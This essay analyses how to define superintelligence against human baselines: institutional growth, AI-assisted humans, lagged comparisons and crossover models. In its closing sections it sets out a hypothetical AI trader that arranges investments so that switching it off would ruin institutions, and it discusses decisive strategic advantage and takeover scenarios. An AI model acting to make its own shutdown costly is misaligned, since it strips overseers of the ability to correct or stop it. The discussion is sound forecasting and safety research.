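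Under the AI Futures Project's gap rule, if the best person alone gained 17 points, the threshold would rise by about 50. But one exceptional person would not raise the best-human baseline in every field. A commenter on *SRG 4* pointed out that even someone far more intelligent than John von Neumann would lack the time and memory to become an expert in everything. Raising the baseline in all of them would take many enhanced people who chose different careers.

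### How fast do institutions improve?

Institutions can change what people achieve together without waiting for a new generation. *SRG 4* lists earlier examples, including writing, printing, currency and better forms of business organisation. But *Superintelligence 6* notes that achieving even the couple of percent a year that Bostrom estimated takes a vast effort.

At 2% a year, capability doubles in

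$$\frac{\ln 2}{\ln 1.02}\approx 35\text{ years.}$$

At 2% growth a year, capability rises by 64% in 25 years, while a child selected today is growing up, and takes about 116 years to rise tenfold. These figures probably overstate the effect of better institutions, since better machines and more capital also raise productivity. If better organisation contributed half of the 2%, it alone would take 70 years to double capability.

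Growth may not compound. The economist Thomas Philippon argued in 2022 that productivity has tended to rise by constant amounts rather than constant percentages. If capability starts at 100 and gains 2 units a year, the first doubling takes 50 years and the second takes 100. The civilisation baseline would still rise, but it would fall further and further behind one that grew 2% a year.

Studies of *research productivity*, the progress made per researcher, suggest that even steady progress requires more and more researchers. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2020) found that keeping up the regular doubling in the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the US economy, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years.

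This is because the problems at the frontier have become harder, or at least each percentage point of improvement has, not because researchers have become less able. A modern chip designer could solve the problems of 1971 far more easily than engineers did then. The civilisation baseline has kept rising on problems of fixed difficulty, largely because countries kept adding researchers. If the number of researchers stopped growing and productivity kept halving every 13 years, annual growth of 2% would fall to 1% after 13 years. The decline might slow down, though, since fewer discoveries would leave more easy ones for later.

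The baseline for human groups would rise if groups could get more out of the same people. Anita Woolley and colleagues (2010) gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, a range of tasks such as puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and a single factor, which the researchers called *collective intelligence*, accounted for over 40% of the differences in performance. It was only weakly related to the members' average or highest IQ, and more strongly related to how well they read other people's emotions and how evenly they shared the conversation.

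If that is right, an organisation could become much more capable in weeks by changing how its teams work. Others dispute the claim. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson (2017) reanalysed data from several studies and found that a general factor explained little of groups' performance on many of the tasks. In new experiments that year, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta found that members' own IQs accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, and that taking turns made no clear difference. Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues replied in 2021 with data from 1,356 groups, in which the way members worked together predicted performance better than their individual skills did.

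The size of the effect is still unsettled, and small groups doing short tasks are a poor model of a civilisation. The dispute matters for how quickly the human baseline can rise, because if group performance mostly reflects the members' own intelligence, improving groups means improving people, which is slow.

Forecasting offers better evidence for the value of organisation because forecasts can be checked against what happened. From 2011 to 2015 a US intelligence research agency ran a forecasting tournament on world politics. Philip Tetlock, who led the winning team, reported that about an hour of training improved accuracy by around 10%. Teams of ordinary forecasters beat the average of individual forecasts by about 10%, and prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, beat those teams by about 20%. Teams of the best forecasters from earlier rounds beat the markets by 15 to 30%.

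Pavel Atanasov and colleagues (2017) found that individual forecasts were more accurate than prediction market prices when combined with a formula that gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records. Good organisation can clearly improve forecasts somewhat within a year or two. But an organisation can make each of these improvements only once, and a government that ignores its best forecasters gains nothing from them. The civilisation baseline would rise much faster than 2% a year only with a steady supply of such inventions and institutions willing to use them.

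### Baselines can fall

Population decline would lower some baselines much more than others. The United Nations projected in 2024 that world population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s and then decline. If women have 1.5 children on average, each generation is about 71% as large as the one before, so after three generations the population is 36% of its original size. Total human thinking would fall by almost two thirds. The typical person's ability need not change, and the best person's would fall only slightly. If IQ follows a normal curve, the highest IQ among eight billion people drops by about 2.4 points when the population shrinks to 36%.

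Institutions can also destroy ability faster than they build it. The Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities, and Allied bombing later destroyed many of their buildings. Fabian Waldinger (2016) compared departments with different losses and found that output fell about four times as much when a department lost a tenth of its scientists as when it lost a tenth of its buildings. The effect of the dismissals was still visible in 1980. Some of the dismissed scientists continued their work abroad, so the world lost less than Germany did.

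Skills can disappear when nobody practises them. When the United States began refurbishing its W76 nuclear warheads, it needed a material called Fogbank, which it had last made in the 1980s. Congress's audit office reported in 2009 that the government had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left. Relearning the process cost tens of millions of dollars and delayed the programme. Heavy reliance on AI could cause similar losses in far more occupations.

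The skills of typical adults can decline while those of the best do not. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, tested about 160,000 adults in 2022 and 2023. Compared with a decade earlier, literacy had clearly improved only in Finland and Denmark, and in most other countries it had stagnated or fallen. The least skilled adults accounted for much of the decline. An unchanged AI system could therefore overtake the typical adult while remaining just as far behind the best.

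### Is enhancement too slow to matter?

If AI keeps improving quickly, human gains will hardly affect when it passes most thresholds. Suppose a system doubles in capability every year, and the civilisation baseline rises by 2% a year for 25 years. The baseline would end up 64% higher, which would delay the system in passing it by less than nine months. Ordinary embryo selection would contribute almost nothing in that time, because the first selected children would just be starting work. Even over 50 years, Shulman and Bostrom expected its effects to be significant but probably not drastic. Drugs and implants could help people sooner, but there is no evidence yet that they can add more than a few points in healthy adults.

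If AI development paused for 50 years and civilisation's capability grew 2% a year, civilisation would be 2.7 times as capable by the end. Children born from embryos selected today would be in mid-career, and people born through repeated embryo selection might have been doing research for 15 years. An AI system that was slightly better than the best people when the pause began could be well below the best people when it ended.

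The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) studies how to make advanced AI safe. Its *New Paper* (2013) suggested that repeated selection might be one of only two kinds of human enhancement powerful enough to improve the odds of solving that problem before someone builds AGI. The other was running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer. But MIRI was unsure whether smarter people would help. They might be wiser about AI, or they might just build it sooner, because work on AGI is easier to divide among many people than work on making it safe.

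AI could also speed up the biology, for example by finding a reliable way to make eggs from stem cells or working out which genetic variants affect intelligence. Children would still take as long to grow up, so it would be about 25 years before people selected as embryos could work in a laboratory. To move the baselines sooner, AI would have to find a treatment that greatly improved adult brains, and people would have to test it and agree to take it. There is no good evidence that such a treatment is possible. The weak effects of existing drugs don't rule it out, though, because researchers found most of those drugs while looking for something else.

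An AI system able to make such a discovery would probably already be better than the best human biologists, so enhancement of this kind would come too late to affect when AI passed that threshold. It could still affect whether AI stayed above the threshold and how long AI took to overtake civilisation as a whole.

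## Whether help from AI counts as human ability

Bostrom's human baseline includes technological aids, but only those of about 2014, so it excludes today's AI systems. Anyone who compares AI with present-day people has to decide whether those people are allowed to use AI.

Whether help from AI counts can change the human score a great deal. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on doctors who use AI, describes a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed patients from written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model since replaced by much better ones, scored 76%, and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The human score is therefore 74% if people must work without AI and 76% if they may use it. One could even argue for 92%, because the doctors with GPT-4 could have handed in its answers.

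### Why AI help might count

People already treat most tools as part of what a person can do. A firm hiring an accountant expects her to use a spreadsheet and doesn't ask how well she would work without one. The member of Grace's reading group who wanted Bostrom's lines to slope upwards expected people to take AI tools for granted in the same way. This is a reasonable prediction about how people will use the word "superintelligent", but it doesn't show that they would be right to raise the threshold.

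A better reason for counting AI help is that a new AI system will enter a world that already has other AI. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, criticises scenarios in which a single self-improving agent faces people who have no other advanced AI. He expects AI to develop as a growing collection of services, each with a limited task, such as translating text, designing aircraft or developing new services. He argues that because developers can automate AI research a piece at a time, they will have, or "readily could" have, superintelligent services before anyone builds a superintelligent agent. People facing such an agent could then use superintelligent advice and security systems.

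Drexler therefore distinguishes Bostrom's superpowers, whose baseline rises with everyone else's AI, from *supercapabilities*, which need only be enormous by present standards. An agent with supercapabilities might be unable to overpower a well-defended world, but only if people had already built the defences. Drexler imagines AI systems competing as attackers and defenders in simulations, with the defenders given far more resources. People would then install the defences that worked and keep watch for threats before a dangerous agent existed. If people had the same AI but had never used it this way, their world would be much easier to overpower. For this purpose, the baseline should include only the defences people have built, not those their AI could have designed.

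The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a similar argument in 2018 about the speed of takeoff. He expected weaker AI to transform the world before anyone built a powerful AGI, because a slightly worse AGI would be easier to build and have almost as big an effect. He predicted that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year.

Christiano thought the best objection was the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. If the last system before AGI were like a chimpanzee, it would be of little use, and AGI would arrive in a world much like the present one. He answered that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for scientific ability, whereas developers try to make every version of an AI system useful. Experience with language models has since supported him on this point, because people found plenty of uses for models far worse than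 experts.

### The copying problem

The main objection to counting AI help as human ability is that the comparison may no longer measure people. If a doctor scores 92% by copying GPT-4's answers, the score measures GPT-4's ability. A patient with no medical training could get the same score by copying the same answers.

Copying also makes it impossible for AI to pass the threshold. Let *h* be what a person can do alone and *m* what the AI can do. Someone who is free to use either answer, and who knows which is better, can do at least as well as the better of the two:

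$$\text{aided ability}\geq\max(h,m).$$

The AI's own ability is *m*, so however capable it becomes, it can equal the aided person but never exceed them. An AI that cured every disease and proved every theorem would still be no better than a person who asked it for the cures and proofs. Genewein and colleagues avoid this result by limiting their human experts to the technology of 2010.

One odd result of counting AI help as human ability is that a system can stop being a superintelligence without changing. Suppose a company builds a system far better than anything the public can use. While the company keeps it secret, the system greatly exceeds other people, even when they use the AI tools available to them. Once the company releases it, everyone can copy its answers, so it no longer exceeds people who use it.

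Definitions based on the gap between top and typical people fail in the opposite direction. If everyone copies the same AI, the best person and the median professional have the same score, so the gap between them is zero. A version of the AI Futures Project's gap rule with a moving human baseline would then put the threshold at the AI's own level, and the AI would count as superintelligent because everyone was copying it.

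One could let people use any AI except the one under test. That prevents them from copying it, but it makes the result depend on which other systems are available. If two companies release equally good systems in the same week, neither system exceeds people who can use the other, even if both are far beyond anyone working alone.

### Comparing AI with people who use older AI

Another fix is to let people use only AI that predates the system under test by a set time. For example, evaluators could compare the newest AI with people using last year's AI, which rules out help from both the system under test and its closest rivals.

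The simplest version assumes that people's ability just follows that of the older AI. Suppose AI ability starts at *A*<sub>0</sub> and grows at a continuous rate *r*, and people use AI that is *d* years old. The newest AI's lead, as a ratio, is

$$\frac{A_0e^{rt}}{A_0e^{r(t-d)}}=e^{rd}.$$

The time *t* cancels out, so the lead stays constant. For a tenfold lead, *rd* must equal ln 10, or about 2.3. With a lag of one year, AI ability must grow tenfold every year. The table gives the lead for other rates and lags.

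| Yearly growth in AI ability | Lag of 3 months | Lag of 1 year | Lag of 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.2 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 times | 1.5 | 5 | 25 |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 10 | 100 |

If the human baseline is people using year-old AI, the threshold measures how fast AI improves rather than how capable it is. If AI ability doubles every year for 20 years, it rises about a millionfold, but the lead over people with year-old AI is still only twofold. If growth slows from tenfold to twofold a year, the lead falls from tenfold to twofold within a year. The newest system would then miss a tenfold threshold that a less capable earlier system had passed.

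The length of the lag matters just as much. A tenfold lead over people with three-month-old AI would require 10,000-fold growth a year. The concept of superintelligence doesn't specify a lag, so the result depends largely on which one is chosen.

The formula also leaves out what people can do without AI. Suppose unaided people have an ability level of 100, AI starts at 50 and doubles every year, and people may use year-old AI if it is better than they are. AI reaches 100 after one year and 200 after two, when year-old AI only matches unaided people. The newest AI then leads by a factor of 2, and the lead stays there because the AI people can use also doubles every year. Compared with unaided people, AI would lead by a factor of 4 after three years and 512 after ten.

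People may also fail to keep up with the older AI. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI tools had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. They expected 2.5 times by March 2027. That is growth of about 54% in one year and 25% in the next, whereas METR's time horizons for AI have recently grown about tenfold a year. The two measures aren't directly comparable, since a model that can do tasks ten times as long need not produce ten times as much value. The survey answers may also be too high. METR's staff gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they knew of earlier evidence that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

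Even so, the figures suggest that the value of people's work is growing much more slowly than AI ability. If that is right, AI's lead over aided people grows every year, and AI could eventually pass any threshold set as a multiple of what aided people can do.

A constant lead could still be decisive in a conflict. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepts for the sake of argument Christiano's forecast that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. At that speed, a three-year lead would be equivalent to a lead of 30 to 300 years during the Industrial Revolution. Kokotajlo thinks 30 years would be enough. He guesses that the Germany of 1939 could probably have beaten the whole world of 1910, and points out that iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860.

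In the formula, multiplying *r* by ten therefore has the same effect as multiplying *d* by ten. But at 2% growth a year, 30 years of progress makes an economy only 1.8 times as large. If Kokotajlo is right about Germany, a tenfold lead is far more than a country or an AI needs to win. His examples are rough historical judgements, though, and he says he is no historian.

A project could get such a lead by keeping discoveries secret. In Kokotajlo's model, every project can use all published discoveries plus its own secret ones. Suppose the leading project makes 12 discoveries a year, nine others make 10 each, and they all publish half. Each year the leader gains access to 57 discoveries and each rival to 56, so the leader gets further ahead even though the others together make 90 discoveries to its 12. But it is less than 2% ahead. To gain a decisive lead, it would need to keep more secrets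 or use its discoveries to speed up its research. Kokotajlo expects both, and he puts the chance that one project could gain such an advantage at 30% or more, even if AI progress is spread across many projects.

### How well people use AI

The copying problem depends on people making the best possible use of AI, which they rarely do in experiments. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal curve, the average person with AI did about as well as someone at the 70th percentile without it.

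But human-AI combinations did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. This figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most studies never tested the AI by itself. Leaving out eight experiments with unusual results reduced the shortfall to 0.20 standard deviations. The results also varied widely between experiments. Because the analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, many of the models in it are older than those now in use.

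In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, the same team (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) had found a similar shortfall, 0.23 standard deviations, in over 100 experiments with mostly older kinds of AI. Combining people and AI brought gains when people alone were better than the AI and losses when the AI was better. Similarly, doctors using the model in the GPT-4 trial scored 16 percentage points lower than the model alone.

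A person has to know when an AI is right to benefit from copying it. Sánchez describes experiments in which doctors' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestion was wrong, and even doctors trained in how AI works followed bad advice. Judging an AI's answer can take much of the skill needed to produce one. An AI can therefore outperform people who use its help, even though it couldn't outperform them if they always knew when to copy it.

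Chess players were among the first to see what people could add to a computer's play. In 1998 Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a match in which both used computers. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess a month earlier, but the computer-aided match ended 3–3. The computers narrowed the gap between the two men by largely cancelling out Kasparov's advantage in calculation.

In 2005 two American amateurs with three computers won an online chess tournament open to any combination of people and machines. They beat grandmasters who also had computers, apparently because they were better at getting useful answers out of the programs. Chess programs then had weaknesses that a person could correct, but they are now so strong that a human partner rarely improves on them. In correspondence chess, where players may use computers, nearly all top-level games are now draws.

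AI help has brought clearer benefits in medical screening. A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms checked either by radiologists with AI or by two radiologists, the standard method. According to Sánchez, radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0, and did 44% less reading. In the final results, published in 2026, radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for the standard method, without more false alarms. But no group of scans went to AI alone, so the trial can't show whether AI would have done better or worse without the radiologists.

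### Unaided ability changes too

People can learn from AI even if they are later tested without it. Professional Go players choose their moves without a computer, but since 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol, they have been able to study the play of superhuman programs. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used one such program to evaluate 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021, comparing the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's preferred move. The quality of play changed little from 1950 until 2016, then rose clearly.

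Players also began to depart from known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Before AlphaGo, moves that nobody had tried in the same position were on average 0.61 points worse than other moves on the researchers' index of quality. Afterwards, familiar moves improved by 0.60 points and new ones by 1.11, which narrowed the gap to about 0.09 points.

Shin and colleagues found evidence that the players had not simply memorised the program's moves. About 60% of the players' moves differed from the program's choice, and these improved as well. So did moves from the 21st to the 50th, by which point 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before. Players also responded better when an opponent departed from the program's recommended play. The study had no comparison group without access to AI, so other changes could have contributed, but the timing makes AI the most likely cause.

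Reliance on AI might instead weaken unaided skills. Sánchez describes a Polish study of 19 doctors who perform colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. AI can mark possible growths on the screen as the doctor works. The study compared 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI, some before the doctors' clinics introduced it and some after. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the later ones. A change in patients or workload between the two periods could explain part of the fall.

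A newer Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The seven less experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9% of patients before they had AI, 39.5% while they used it and 36.3% afterwards. Their patients in the last period were older and more often had symptoms. After adjustment for such differences, the rate was almost the same in the first and last periods, though three of these doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last period.

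AI made no clear difference to how often the six experienced doctors found growths, either during or after its use. Their odds of finding a growth in the last period were 0.93 times those in the first, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish decline is equivalent to odds of 0.73 times the original, so the Norwegian result nearly rules out a loss of that size among these doctors. But the two studies counted different kinds of growth, and neither followed many doctors.

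AI may help people while they are training. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI later did better on measures of quality, but six doctors are too few to settle the question. How people use AI may matter more than how long they use it. Go players study a program's moves and then have to play without it, whereas a doctor who relies on marks on a screen may get less practice at finding growths.

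Unaided ability is also becoming harder to measure. In early 2025, METR found that experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI. That August, it began a second experiment with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks, randomly allowing or banning AI for each task. METR (2026) reported in February that when AI was allowed, the ten programmers returning from the first experiment took 18% less time and the new ones took 4% less, but neither result was precise enough to rule out the possibility that AI made no difference.

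METR considered even these estimates unreliable, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks that they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One participant didn't finish any of the tasks for which AI was banned. Another programmer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. AI would probably have helped most with the missing people and tasks, so its true benefit was probably larger than estimated. Volunteers who agree to work without AI for pay may soon be an unusual group of people.

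### Matching the baseline to the question

A definition of superintelligence needs an unaided human baseline, or at least one that excludes modern AI, because otherwise people could match any system by copying its answers and no system could pass the threshold. People can still use ordinary tools such as reference books and spreadsheets. The definition should also give a date for the baseline, since Go players were better in 2021 than in 2015, even without a computer at the board. An unaided baseline is also the right way to assess how people would cope if AI systems failed, or whether a doctor could notice an AI's mistake without help.

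Predicting whether a new system could overpower the rest of the world requires comparing it with humans who have AI help. As Drexler argues, people would use their own AI against the system, and ignoring this would make the system look more dangerous than it is. But people can't count on help from the system itself, its copies, or other systems that might side with it.

An employer deciding whether to replace staff should look at both what people achieve with AI and what AI achieves alone. In the GPT-4 trial, the doctors who had the model made poor use of it, so comparing them only with the doctors who didn't have it would wrongly suggest that the model was nearly useless for diagnosis.

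The comparison with older AI suits people who have to check a new model but trust only models they have already tested. The lag is then the time that testing takes. If AI ability grows fivefold a year and testing takes three months, the checkers can use AI that is about two-thirds as capable as the new model. If testing takes a year, their AI is only a fifth as capable. Longer testing gives them more reason to trust their AI but leaves it further behind the new model.

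## Whether AI could pass a higher threshold before a lower one

Using different baselines for different questions makes sense, but the order of two thresholds can change if their baselines differ. Bostrom's chart puts crossover, the point after which a system's improvement comes mainly from its own work, below strong superintelligence. In October 2014 a member of Grace's reading group noticed that human progress could reverse this order.

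### The argument from human progress

The argument, from a comment on *Superintelligence 6*, has three premises:

1. Human civilisation may become more capable, through the enhancement of individuals, new technology or better institutions.
2. If it does, the crossover rises, because a system then has to outdo more capable people to become the main source of its own improvement.
3. Strong superintelligence stays where it is, because Bostrom measured it from the humanity of 2014.

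The commenter concluded that AI could "in principle" reach strong superintelligence before crossover.

The first premise is safe, though most human gains are slow, and the third is a correct reading of the book. The second needs the extra assumption that people use some of their new ability to improve AI. If civilisation becomes twice as capable but puts the whole gain into medicine, the crossover doesn't move. Some human progress also helps the system, as when better chips let engineers test more ideas and let the system do more work.

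With that assumption, the conclusion follows, but only as a possibility. A threshold that rises by 1% won't overtake one that is vastly higher, and the commenter didn't estimate how much people would have to improve. The improvement needed ranges from none to enormous, depending on the case.

### A reply that changes the baseline

The member who wanted Bostrom's lines to slope upwards agreed with everything except the third premise. If people come to expect more of a system before calling it strongly superintelligent, the threshold for strong superintelligence will rise with human ability and stay far above it.

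The two commenters could agree completely about what AI and people will be able to do. Both compared AI with the people of its own day for the crossover. For strong superintelligence, the first commenter compared AI with the people of 2014, while the second still compared it with the people of its own day.

Human progress can raise the civilisation baseline above the threshold for strong superintelligence only if the two are based on humanity's ability in different years. If both use the same year, strong superintelligence is always the higher threshold, because it is set at ten times humanity's ability.

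### How slow would AI have to be?

A simple model shows how much human progress a reversal would take. It leaves out the crossover for now and compares strong superintelligence, fixed at the starting date, with the civilisation of the AI's own day. Suppose civilisation's ability starts at *C*<sub>0</sub> and grows at a continuous rate *g*, while an AI system's starts at *A*<sub>0</sub> and grows at a faster rate *r*. Strong superintelligence is *k* times *C*<sub>0</sub>. The system reaches it at time

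$$t_{\text{strong}}=\frac{\ln k+\ln(C_0/A_0)}{r}$$

and matches the civilisation of its own day at time

$$t_{\text{civ}}=\frac{\ln(C_0/A_0)}{r-g}.$$

Strong superintelligence therefore comes first if

$$\frac{g}{r}>\frac{\ln k}{\ln k+\ln(C_0/A_0)}.$$

If the system starts with a millionth of civilisation's ability and "vastly" means ten times, the right-hand side is 1/7, so civilisation must grow at more than a seventh of the AI's rate. The table gives the results for *g* = 0.02, or about 2% a year.

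| AI's growth rate *r* | Reaches fixed strong superintelligence | Matches the civilisation of its own day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Year 806 | Never |
| 0.05 | Year 322 | Year 461 |
| 0.10 | Year 161 | Year 173 |
| 0.14 | Year 115 | Year 115 |
| 0.20 | Year 81 | Year 77 |
| 1.00 | Year 16 | Year 14 |

In the third row, the system is ten times as capable as the original civilisation by year 161. But people have improved 25-fold by then, so the system is only 40% as capable as the civilisation around it. The first commenter would call it strongly superintelligent, and the second would say it hasn't yet caught up with humanity.

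AI can reach strong superintelligence before it overtakes civilisation only if civilisation has already passed that level, measured by the standards of the starting date. In the third row, civilisation passed it in year 115.

A reversal therefore requires AI to take more than 115 years. That minimum falls to 35 years if "vastly" means only twice as capable, and rises to about 345 years if it means a thousand times as capable.

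AI is unlikely to improve that slowly unless something stops it. METR's time horizons have grown tenfold a year. They don't measure ability relative to civilisation, but such fast growth is hard to reconcile with the 15% a year or less that a reversal needs in this example. A long pause could have the same effect as slow growth. In the last row of the table, developers would have to stop work for about 99 years before the system caught up with civilisation.

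### Strong superintelligence before crossover

The original argument was about crossover, which depends on how much ability the system and civilisation each put into improving the system. Suppose the system spends a share *s* of its ability on improving itself, and civilisation spends a share *u* of its own on improving the system. The system passes the crossover when

$$sA>uC.$$

When it reaches the fixed level of strong superintelligence, its ability *A* is *kC*<sub>0</sub>. It is still short of the crossover at that moment only if

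$$\frac{C}{C_0}>\frac{ks}{u}.$$

For example, if the system spends 10% of its ability on itself, civilisation spends 0.1% on the system, and *k* is 10, civilisation must have become 1,000 times as capable. At 2% a year that takes almost 350 years, as the philosopher David Thorstad calculates in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022). So much growth is necessary because civilisation spends so little of its ability on the system. The system can supply most of the effort once it has a hundredth of civilisation's ability, long before it matches civilisation.

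| System's share spent on itself | Civilisation's share spent on the system | Human growth needed for a reversal |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | More than 1,000-fold |
| 10% | 1% | More than 100-fold |
| 1% | 1% | More than 10-fold |
| 1% | 20% | None |
| 0% | Any | None |

The shares matter far more than human progress does. In the fourth row, a system ten times as capable as civilisation supplies 10 units of effort for every 20 that people supply, so it is still short of the crossover. Letting the threshold for strong superintelligence rise with civilisation, as the second commenter wanted, wouldn't restore the usual order in this case, because the system would still be ten times as capable as civilisation while doing only a third of the work on itself.

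The shares are also likely to change. Bostrom expected AI to attract more interest and investment as it reached human level, which would raise civilisation's share. But Grace found reason to doubt that more funding always produces more progress. Government funding for renewable energy rose steeply in the early 1980s, yet several measures of progress hardly departed from their earlier trends. If extra spending on AI produces little useful work, the crossover rises by less than one would expect from the spending.

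In the table's last row, people keep the system from doing any work on itself, so it never passes the crossover, however capable it becomes. Such a rule is plausible. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of AI that helps to build its successors, mentions company policies, industry practices and laws that could restrict this kind of work. It is less plausible that people could build something far more capable than humanity without its help. They would have to do all the research themselves, and they would be more tempted to let the system do it as the system improved.

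A system could also remain short of the crossover because other AI systems are helping it. If ten equally good systems share all their improvements, each makes only a tenth of the improvements it receives. All ten could far surpass the humanity of 2014 without any of them passing the crossover.

The crossover could also come earlier than in Bostrom's chart, which puts it above the human baseline. Yudkowsky argues that a system might begin to improve itself rapidly while still a worse programmer than people are. Natural selection produced human intelligence through blind trial and error, without any knowledge of computer science. An AI system that searched for improvements more cleverly than evolution, and far faster than human programmers, might succeed with less intelligence than they have. It could also use each improvement immediately in its next search, whereas evolution could not use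 the intelligence of *Homo erectus* to design *Homo sapiens*.

This shows that human-level skill may not be necessary, but it doesn't show that a search by a weaker system would be practical. Between 10<sup>30</sup> and 10<sup>40</sup> organisms may have lived before humans evolved, and Yudkowsky notes that the true number could be far higher. He also points out that researchers had kept building systems that searched more widely or more cleverly than any before, and none had undergone a rapid takeoff in capability. He therefore put the chance that the next such system would take off at well below 50%, but thought it much more likely that at least one built over the following decades would.

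Passing the crossover early doesn't guarantee that strong superintelligence will follow. Yudkowsky compares self-improvement to a nuclear reaction, which grows only if each fission sets off more than one other on average. A system might be past the crossover, doing all the work of improving itself, and still stall because each improvement makes possible only a smaller one.

### Uneven abilities

An AI system with uneven abilities can pass a higher threshold before a lower one, even without any human progress. Suppose intellectual work consists of ten equally valuable kinds, and an AI system produces a hundred times humanity's output in nine of them but can't do the tenth at all. At today's values, its total output is 90 times humanity's, so it is far past the civilisation baseline by that measure. But it is still below the human baseline if that means doing everything a typical adult can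 do.

The factor of 90 is valid only if extra work keeps its value. If every project needs all ten kinds of work, the system can't finish any of them alone. Whether the system has matched civilisation therefore depends partly on how many useful projects it can finish without the ability it lacks.

The ability AI lacks for the lower threshold could be one that is hard to train. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, much recent progress has come from training systems on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and progress may stall where no such check exists. The paper also argues that a model with an unlimited time horizon might still lack creativity, or the ability to keep learning or to learn from few examples. AI could therefore supply unlimited research labour of some kinds and still be below human level in others.

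By the time an AI's weakest ability reaches human level, its other abilities may be far above that level. One participant in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion argued that such a system would be superintelligent as soon as the quality of its thinking matched a person's, because it would already have other advantages. It would then pass the threshold for human-level ability in everything and a threshold for superintelligence at almost the same time.

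Speed can be uneven too. Another participant imagined a big, clever tortoise that takes an hour to understand a sentence but can solve one of the hardest problems in mathematics. It would beat the best mathematicians at finding a proof if time didn't count, but lose to a typical adult in an ordinary conversation.

A system without general intelligence might even prevail against people. One comment described an AI trader that arranges its investments so that switching it off would ruin many powerful institutions, while leaving it running would make them richer. The arrangement would become more effective as the system gained control of more of the economy. Judged by who would win a conflict, the system might then be ahead of civilisation, even if it couldn't write a decent short story. But the scenario is hypothetical, and people might unwind the investments in a way the system was too narrow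 to foresee.

### Many copies

Even a system with no weaknesses could match civilisation before it surpassed the best people. Suppose it is exactly as good as a competent professional at everything, and each copy works at human speed for all 168 hours of the week. About 1.9 billion copies would do as much work as eight billion people working 40 hours a week. If each copy worked ten times as fast, 190 million would be enough.

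Together, these copies would reach the civilisation baseline if it measures total work. But none of them would be a superintelligence under definitions that compare AI with the best individuals, because the best person in each field would still be better than any copy. This would remain true even if there were ten times as many copies doing ten times humanity's work.

*II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, a 2024 forecast from Situational Awareness, describes the same order. In its scenario, hundreds of millions of human-level systems automate AI research and make a decade of progress in a year or less, which leads to systems vastly better than people. Working around the clock at human speed, 200 million copies would do the work of 840 million people, far more than the world's researchers do but only about a tenth of humanity's total. AI would therefore overtake people in AI research first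 through the number of copies, and only later through the quality of its thinking.

### Tasks with a ceiling

The order can also reverse in noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), where an AI system can play perfectly without being better than people, because any careful adult can learn to do the same. A definition that requires a system to greatly exceed people at every task would therefore exclude every possible system.

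To avoid this, Yudkowsky's *Superintelligent*, a 2016 entry on the AI safety wiki Arbital, defines several levels of performance on a given class of problems. A "par-human" system performs about as well as most people. A "weakly superhuman" one beats everybody most of the time and most people all the time, while a "strongly superhuman" one beats everybody by a significant margin. An "optimal" system performs as well as possible. A superintelligence must be strongly superhuman or at least optimal in every cognitive domain, so it may draw at noughts and crosses as long as it plays optimally.

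Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* adds a level that depends on whether people can spot a system's errors. A system is efficient relative to people if they can't predict which way its estimates will be wrong or find a better plan than its own. Its estimate of the number of hydrogen atoms in a star may be wrong, but people should not be able to tell in advance that it will be 10% too high, because the system could use the same reasoning to correct it. According to the entry, a system that is efficient relative to all of humanity in every domain is almost certainly superintelligent.

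Efficiency and superhuman performance can come in either order. A perfect player of noughts and crosses is efficient but not superhuman. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an amateur Go player, won 14 of 15 games against a leading Go program by exploiting a weakness that another program had found. The program normally played far better than any person, so it was superhuman without being efficient.

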